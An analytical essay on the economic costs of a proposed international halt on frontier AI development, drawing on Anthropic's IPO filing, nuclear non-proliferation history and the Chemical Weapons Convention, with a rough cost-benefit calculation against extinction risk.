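Under a halt, Anthropic could keep selling the models it already had. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. This is probably because customers move to the newest model on offer. If nobody released a newer one, they would have little reason to leave, so revenue would be unlikely to collapse within months of a halt.

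Falling prices would probably do more damage. By the same account, models that anyone can download are only about four months behind the best paid ones, and the price of processing text with AI has dropped 97 percent since the end of 2024. Companies have kept their revenue growing partly by releasing better models that they can charge more for. Under a halt, they would have to compete on price and service instead. Users would still benefit from AI, and pay less for it, but the companies would earn less.

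Eichengreen and colleagues, who proposed the hardwired pause, warn in Mint that developers of frontier models could instead become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them, because nobody could legally train a rival. Whether a monopoly or a price war followed would depend on how many companies had models near the frontier when the halt began. Several do now, so a price war seems more likely, at least at first.

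In October, the stock market valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, which gives a rough idea of how much of its value depends on growth. Some of that growth would come from businesses that have barely started using existing models, and a halt would allow it. This kind of growth could last a long time, as factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. The rest depends on better models. Nobody can say reliably how much of the $1.5 trillion depends on each kind of growth.

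Anthropic seems to regard better models as essential. thezvi interprets the filing to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals without this. That concern is about competition, so if a halt also bound its rivals, Anthropic would not fall behind them by stopping, although it might still disappoint its investors.

A halt would cause some losses that would never appear in a company's accounts. Future general-purpose models might speed up medical research or make energy cheaper, and Scher and colleagues list lost benefits among the drawbacks of their plan. The plan's exemptions would let specialised tools keep improving, but it would forbid a general system that made scientists in every field much faster. For the public, this is probably the largest possible loss and the hardest to estimate.

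### Who would bear the loss

Investors would be the first to lose from a halt. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company would owe the money even if demand fell, while its customers can leave at any time. Yeni Şafak equates the commitment to nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026, though at the third-quarter pace it is about six.

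The damage from a halt would spread, because AI companies depend on each other's money. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that five large technology companies issued $218 billion in bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and cites a Bank of America estimate that the industry's capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. So the longer governments wait to impose a halt, the more debt it would put at risk.

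Part of this loss might happen without a halt. The largest technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, as investors worried about the cost of AI, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. If those investors are right, a halt would bring some of the losses forward.

A halt would force AI researchers to change fields, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Many more people build data centres and make chips, and some of them would lose work. But workers whom future models could replace would have longer to adjust. Scher and colleagues think this could win support for a halt from people who don't worry about losing control of AI.

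Countries without a frontier developer would lose little current income, and they could still run published models. They would give up the chance to build a leading AI industry and would have to buy the best services from American or Chinese companies. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have more to lose now, because their companies supply the chips and chipmaking machines.

### How nuclear agreements treated commerce

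The NPT's negotiators protected the nuclear industry. Article IV recognizes the right to civilian nuclear energy and promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Countries without the bomb could expect this help in return for renouncing it.

The trade was risky because some of what suppliers shared was useful for weapons. Dodge and Hochberg argue that Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme spread the technology it was meant to control, and India's use of a Canadian-supplied reactor for its 1974 test supports their argument. Suppliers then became more selective. AI Frontiers describes the resulting system as essentially an export cartel, which lets some countries have nuclear energy and denies it to those determined to make weapons.

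Governments did sometimes give up nuclear business for the sake of arms control. In the 1970s, France dropped contracts to build reprocessing plants in South Korea and Pakistan under American pressure. In 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States, which left a nearly finished private plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, unused. He hoped other countries would follow, but France, Britain and Japan kept reprocessing. President Reagan reversed the policy in 1981, but American companies stayed away because reprocessing no longer looked profitable.

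At Barnwell, the United States, a leading nuclear power, gave up a commercial technology to prevent the spread of weapons. But it acted alone, the policy lasted four years, and the technology turned out to be worth little.

### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In one part of the nuclear industry, the product was itself the danger, as critics say is true of AI. From the late 1950s, the United States studied using nuclear explosions for civil engineering in a programme called Plowshare. Engineers proposed blasting out harbours and a second Panama canal. A test in Nevada in 1962 dug a crater nearly 400 metres wide and spread fallout over several states. Between 1967 and 1973, the programme also set off three underground blasts in New Mexico and Colorado to release natural gas. The gas was slightly radioactive, and nobody sold it.

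The Soviet Union carried out many more such explosions, over 120 between 1965 and 1988. It used them to put out burning gas wells, create underground storage and map rock formations.

The NPT's negotiators took the idea of peaceful nuclear explosions seriously enough to devote Article V to it. Non-nuclear countries were to receive the benefits at a low price, with the nuclear powers supplying the explosions. But a nuclear device for digging a canal is also a bomb, and any test of one teaches its designers about weapons. India called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion. In a 1976 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union capped individual peaceful explosions at 150 kilotons, the same as weapons tests, so that neither could use them to evade the weapons-test limit.

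The United States ended Plowshare in 1977. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. China wanted an exemption for peaceful explosions until the last months of the negotiations, then settled for a clause that lets a later conference reconsider the question.

Advocates of a halt can fairly cite peaceful nuclear explosions as a civilian use that governments prohibited because nobody could separate it from the military one. But by the time the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty banned them in 1996, the leading powers had spent decades learning that the explosions were dirty, unpopular and rarely cheaper than ordinary methods. If Plowshare, the US program to develop them, had produced billions of dollars in revenue each quarter, Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised to share their benefits, might well have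 survived.

### Why the chemical industry accepted inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a better test, because it reaches into a large and profitable civilian industry. It bans chemical weapons completely, and its inspectors visit ordinary commercial plants. The treaty sorts chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them:

| Category | Example | Rule for industry |
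|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: almost no civilian use | Sarin, a nerve agent | No more than one tonne per country, for research, medicine and protection |
| Schedule 2: some civilian use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Declarations and inspections above set amounts |
| Schedule 3: made in large quantities | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year, inspections above 200 |

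Plants that make large amounts of many other organic chemicals must also be declared. Before the pandemic, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year. For most plants, inspectors give five days' notice and stay no more than a day. Companies can cover equipment or papers unrelated to the treaty.

Chemical companies had reasons to agree to a ban on chemical weapons. Iraq had made such weapons in the 1980s partly with materials and equipment from Western firms, and the industry wanted to repair its reputation. Its representatives advised the negotiators, and governments held trial inspections at working plants to see what inspectors could learn. The ban itself cost companies almost nothing, since they didn't sell nerve agents.

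Trade restrictions also gave American chemical companies a reason to support the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. When the US Senate was deciding whether to approve the treaty in 1997, the industry's trade association warned that staying out could cost its member companies up to $600 million a year in exports. The companies were then lobbying for inspections because they would otherwise lose customers.

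Even so, Congress limited what inspectors could do. The law it passed to carry out the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars samples from leaving the country for analysis. The treaty lets members demand an inspection of any suspicious site, but no member has ever done so.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is good evidence that private companies will let inspectors in when the visits are short, competitors face the same rules and firms in non-member countries lose business. Scher and colleagues borrow much of this, including the trade restrictions on non-members and the model for challenge inspections. But the convention is poor evidence that companies would accept a halt. The chemical industry kept its products and its research into new ones and gave up only a weapon, whereas AI developers would have to accept inspectors and also give up their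 next product.

### Whether the risk outweighs the gain

Advocates of a halt answer that no amount of revenue is worth a serious chance of human extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance should be enough to justify a halt. Whether 10 percent is enough depends on how long the halt lasts and how much growth it prevents, and a rough calculation shows how much these two factors matter.

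Suppose that under a halt the world's output falls short of what it would have been, and that the shortfall grows by s each year, as a share of output. Suppose the halt lasts T years and the economy catches up immediately afterwards. Future output counts for less than present output, by r = 3 percent a year after allowing for growth. Extinction would end all output, starting now. The halt is then worth its cost if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than:

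s × (1 − e^(−rT) × (1 + rT)) / r

| Shortfall grows each year by | Ten-year halt | Thirty-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of output | 0.6% | 4% |
| 2% | 2.5% | 15% |
| 5% | 6% | 38% |
| 10% | 12% | 76% |

By this measure, a ten-year halt that removed a 10 percent risk would be worthwhile unless AI progress would have added more than about eight percentage points to annual growth, which is far more than any rich country has sustained. For a thirty-year halt, the threshold falls to about 1.3 points, and many people in the industry expect AI to add more than that. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so they need either a high estimate of the risk or a modest estimate of the gains.

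Some of the assumptions make a halt look better than it is, and others make it look worse. The economy would probably take years to catch up, which makes a halt more expensive. The calculation also leaves out the value of people's lives, and including it would make preventing extinction far more important. But it leaves out the lives that faster medical progress might save too, which count against a halt. A halt that only postponed the danger would be worth much less than one during which researchers learned to build superintelligence safely.

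The gains and the risk are also connected. AI that added ten percentage points to annual growth would have to do most kinds of work better than people can, which would make it close to the system that advocates of a halt fear. If future models are only slightly better office software, both the risk and the cost of a halt will be small. Critics who predict enormous growth from AI but dismiss the danger need a reason to expect one without the other. Some think developers can make very capable systems safe as they go.

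### Sharing the benefits of existing AI

Advocates also want to copy Article IV of the NPT. Under the MIRI draft, only members could own large clusters of AI chips, and access to AI infrastructure would be a benefit of joining. Countries that don't train frontier models would get a better offer than many countries got under the NPT, because a country can start using an AI service in days, while a reactor takes years to build.

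Shipping AI chips to new members would carry the same risk as Atoms for Peace. Most chips that run models can also train them, so the shipments would spread the capability that the agreement is supposed to contain. Members could instead receive computing as a service from monitored data centres abroad.

The nuclear version of that arrangement is a reserve of reactor fuel that the IAEA keeps in Kazakhstan, so that countries whose supplies fail don't need enrichment plants of their own. Governments have been wary of depending on others for fuel. In the 2000s, for example, Iran turned down a Russian offer to enrich its uranium in Russia. A country whose hospitals and offices ran on foreign AI would be at least as exposed to a cut-off as one that relied on foreign fuel.

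Sharing also does nothing to win over the leading powers. Critics are right that, apart from small sacrifices such as Barnwell, no nuclear bargain asked leading states to forgo growth. The superpowers kept their reactors and their right to build more, and limiting missiles saved them money.

Companies might resist less than the critics expect if the rules also bound their competitors. thezvi interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. In the same filing, Anthropic warns investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Chemical companies also preferred rules that covered everyone, but the treaty let them keep expanding the business they were protecting.
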